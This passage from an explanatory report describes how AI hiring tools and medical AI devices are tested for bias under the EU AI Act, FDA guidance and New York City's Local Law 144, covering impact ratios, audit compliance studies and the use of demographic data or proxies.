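The standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into test procedures. If a provider follows an official standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards were still late in July 2026, and the regulation requires the European Commission to have them and other guidance ready in time. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the standards committee longer to publish them. Without them, providers have no official procedure for deciding how many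 people to test or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

Even after the new dates, many systems will be exempt. A provider that sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 10. A change in a system's users can also affect its performance without ending the exemption.

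Providers of most listed high-risk systems will check their own compliance. Face recognition and other biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and medical devices go through the existing procedure for medical devices. Authorities can demand the test data, order a provider to withdraw a system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also investigate systems already in use, as British regulators have done with police face recognition.

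### Medical devices in the United States

Manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell most medical devices that carry a significant risk, so the agency can examine test results first. In 2021, it and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for AI devices. One is that test data should be independent of training data, and that developers should check for patients, equipment or hospitals that the two share. Such overlap matters because a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, as Zech and colleagues showed. Under other principles, the data should resemble the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex and race, and testing should cover important subgroups.

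Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), manufacturers would describe in their applications where their test data came from, explain how they kept it separate from the development data, and report results for subgroups. Data from several sites would help show that a device works beyond the hospital where it was developed. The draft also covers monitoring after a device goes on sale and labels that explain its limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

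The FDA guidance was still a draft in spring 2026. Hogan Lovells' *FDA device guidance agenda* places the final version on the agency's "B-list" for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The B-list is for documents the FDA will publish if it has the resources. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, said the FDA still planned to issue the final version and that AI devices should be validated in the population they are meant for. Even final guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way to show that its device is safe and effective.

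*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Of these, 93 did not report testing at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned looking at results for demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. A hospital therefore usually can't find out from the public summary whether a device works for patients like its own. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information in confidence, so we can't tell from these figures how many devices went untested.

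### The impact ratio

Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The tool might rank CVs or score video interviews. The law has applied since July 2023, and its main measure takes two steps:

selection rate = applicants selected / applicants

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

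The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* include a worked example. Some of its groups are:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

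The ratio for Black men is 42.0 / 52.2, or 0.81. US discrimination law has long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In this example, only Native American women fall below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90.

The auditor may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate. Native American women make up 0.7% of the applicants here, so the auditor could leave their ratio, the only one below 0.8, out of the published results. A limit based on a group's share is a poor way to exclude unreliable figures. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1% has 1,000 members, more than enough for a reliable rate, yet the auditor may omit its ratio. In the city's second example, which has only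 168 applicants, the auditor must calculate a ratio for a group of four.

The city's first example also contains a mistake. It gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but its rates for Hispanic men and women are 44% and 43%, so the combined rate cannot be 50%. Similar arithmetic checks are worth running on real audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found published audits in which the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants.

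An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group, but it doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of each are qualified to do it well. A tool selects 50 men, including all 40 who are qualified, and 50 women, including only 10 who are qualified. The impact ratio is 1.00, even though the tool rejected three quarters of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. Selecting applicants by coin toss would also give a ratio close to 1.

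A low impact ratio doesn't prove that a tool is inaccurate. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job and 40 of 100 in another, a tool that selects exactly the qualified ones has a ratio of 0.67. In a discrimination case, a low ratio normally leads to an inquiry into whether the selection method predicts performance at work. Local Law 144 requires only the ratio, not that inquiry. Before the rules took effect, one commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that fairness is too complex to reduce to an impact ratio.

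The city's choice of selection rates is practical because auditors can calculate them from data on all applicants. To measure accuracy, an auditor would need to know how well each applicant would have done the job, and nobody learns this about those who were turned away.

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Employers rarely interview half their applicants, so this test can miss larger gaps at the higher cutoffs they use. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.2 apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the overall median, an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 2 points above the lower group's average, it interviews 3.6% of one group and 2.3%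 of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores for this reason.

### Historical data and test data

An audit under Local Law 144 must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants the tool has assessed. In the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* allows test data instead only if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. An employer that has used the tool for only a few months, or never, may therefore be able to use test data. If it does, the published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and where the test data came from.

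According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city has set no requirements for statistical significance or test data, to give auditors flexibility while the field develops. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that employers and software vendors had published by November 2024. About 16% of the reports used test data. With no rules on test data, some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores tend to be equal across groups however the tool treats real people, so the audit doesn't test the tool.

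Historical data can also be unrepresentative. Auditors may pool records from several employers, which may hire for different jobs and use different thresholds. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed any of its own records. If it supplies records for 50 applicants to a pool of 100,000, it could select women half as often as men without noticeably changing the published ratio. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit.

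### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because an employer largely decides whether its tool is covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a tool whose score gets 51% of the weight when an interview gets 49%, but not the same tool if those weights are swapped. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds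 no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and some described clients who had paid for an audit and then not published it. Clients have a financial incentive to withhold low ratios. Failing to publish can cost up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, but a published low ratio could be used as evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit.

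Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their larger collection. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' results, because their reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about half of reports that size would contain at least one. A single low ratio among 30 is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, particularly if it comes from a small group. Auditors can correct for the number of comparisons, as in any search through many subgroups, but the city's rules don't require them to.

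In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

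Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. So the review may have found problems among the more diligent employers, and it can't show how many others failed to publish a required audit. The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to look for unreported violations, so it is unlikely to find evidence of widespread violations even if they exist.

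New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes different rules in other states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't require an audit. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not an audit, though courts there may consider an employer's bias testing as evidence. New York regulates the testing itself, whereas Illinois holds employers liable for discriminatory effects whether or not they have measured them, which still gives them a reason to test.

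### Collecting race and health data to test for bias

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits it was missing for more than half of them.

The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If x people are missing a label, a group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

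selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Both limits assume that all the unlabelled people belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84, and 250 people had no label. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27. In the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. When the researchers assumed instead that the unlabelled people had the same mix of groups as those with labels, the share fell to 28%.

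Asking people for their race, and for their health or disability where these matter, is the obvious remedy, but they may have good reason not to answer. The data can leak, and the organisation that holds it can use it to discriminate. Wright and colleagues cite research in which employers' diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal more about themselves, which led to biased decisions.

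Without demographic data, however, bias can go unnoticed for years. Obermeyer and colleagues needed race in the records to show that a hospital score underestimated Black patients' needs. A model may also infer race when the records omit it. Networks can recognise race from chest X-rays, and a hiring tool may pick up clues from names, schools or addresses. Without race labels, the model can still discriminate, but auditors can't measure it. The privacy objection therefore supports strict limits on who can see the data more than it supports not collecting them.

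EU law takes roughly this approach. Data protection rules generally prohibit companies from processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which the 2026 changes moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The exception already applies, so providers can start testing before their other duties begin. It has several conditions:

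- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be good enough for the test.
- The provider protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and limits who can see them.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

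The 2026 changes also extended the exception to deployers, such as hospitals and employers, and to systems that are not high-risk. This is useful because a gap between groups may appear only at the place where a system is used. Deployers may test for such gaps but don't have to.

Two of the conditions make auditing harder. Deleting the data protects people's privacy, but the provider may have to collect it again to test the next version. And if "no other party" includes outside auditors, the provider can't use this exception to share the data with them. The provider could still run the auditors' tests itself and share the totals, but the auditors would have to trust its labels and calculations.

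One compromise is to infer group membership from a *proxy*, such as using surnames and addresses to guess ethnicity. The company doesn't have to ask anyone, but wrong guesses usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the groups are the same size and the proxy mislabels 20% of each, the people labelled A are 80% A and 20% B, and the reverse is true of those labelled B. The tool selects 47% of the people labelled A and 38% of those labelled B. The measured ratio is 0.81, so the tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule when it actually violates it.

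An auditor who knows the proxy's error rate can correct for it:

true gap = measured gap / (1 − 2 × share mislabelled)

Here the corrected gap is 9 / 0.6, or 15 points, which matches the true gap. The correction works only if the groups are equal in size, the proxy's error rate is the same in both, and its mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions. The last condition can easily fail. If a tool marks down applicants with distinctively Black names, a proxy based on names will identify the applicants the tool treats worst and miss other Black applicants, so the corrected gap will be too large.

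New York City doesn't allow audits to use inferred race or sex. This prevents errors from wrong guesses, but an employer without labels has to use other employers' records or invented test data, which may reveal even less about its own applicants. In the EU, a guess about someone's ethnicity can count as sensitive data, so guessing doesn't necessarily avoid the legal restrictions on that data.

The other compromise is for a trusted third party to hold the demographic data and give the company only the results for each group. NIST's face recognition tests already work much like this, because developers never see the agency's photographs or demographic records. A similar body for hiring or health care would need its own legal basis for holding the data, such as the consent of the people they describe. It also could not publish results for very small groups without risking their members' privacy.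 If a group has only one applicant and a selection rate of zero, anyone who knows that person applied can tell that the tool rejected them.

A shared testing body can compare many products fairly, but its data may not resemble a particular hospital's patients or employer's applicants. To test for local problems, an organisation still needs demographic data about the people it serves, or volunteers willing to provide it, like those the National Physical Laboratory found for its police tests.
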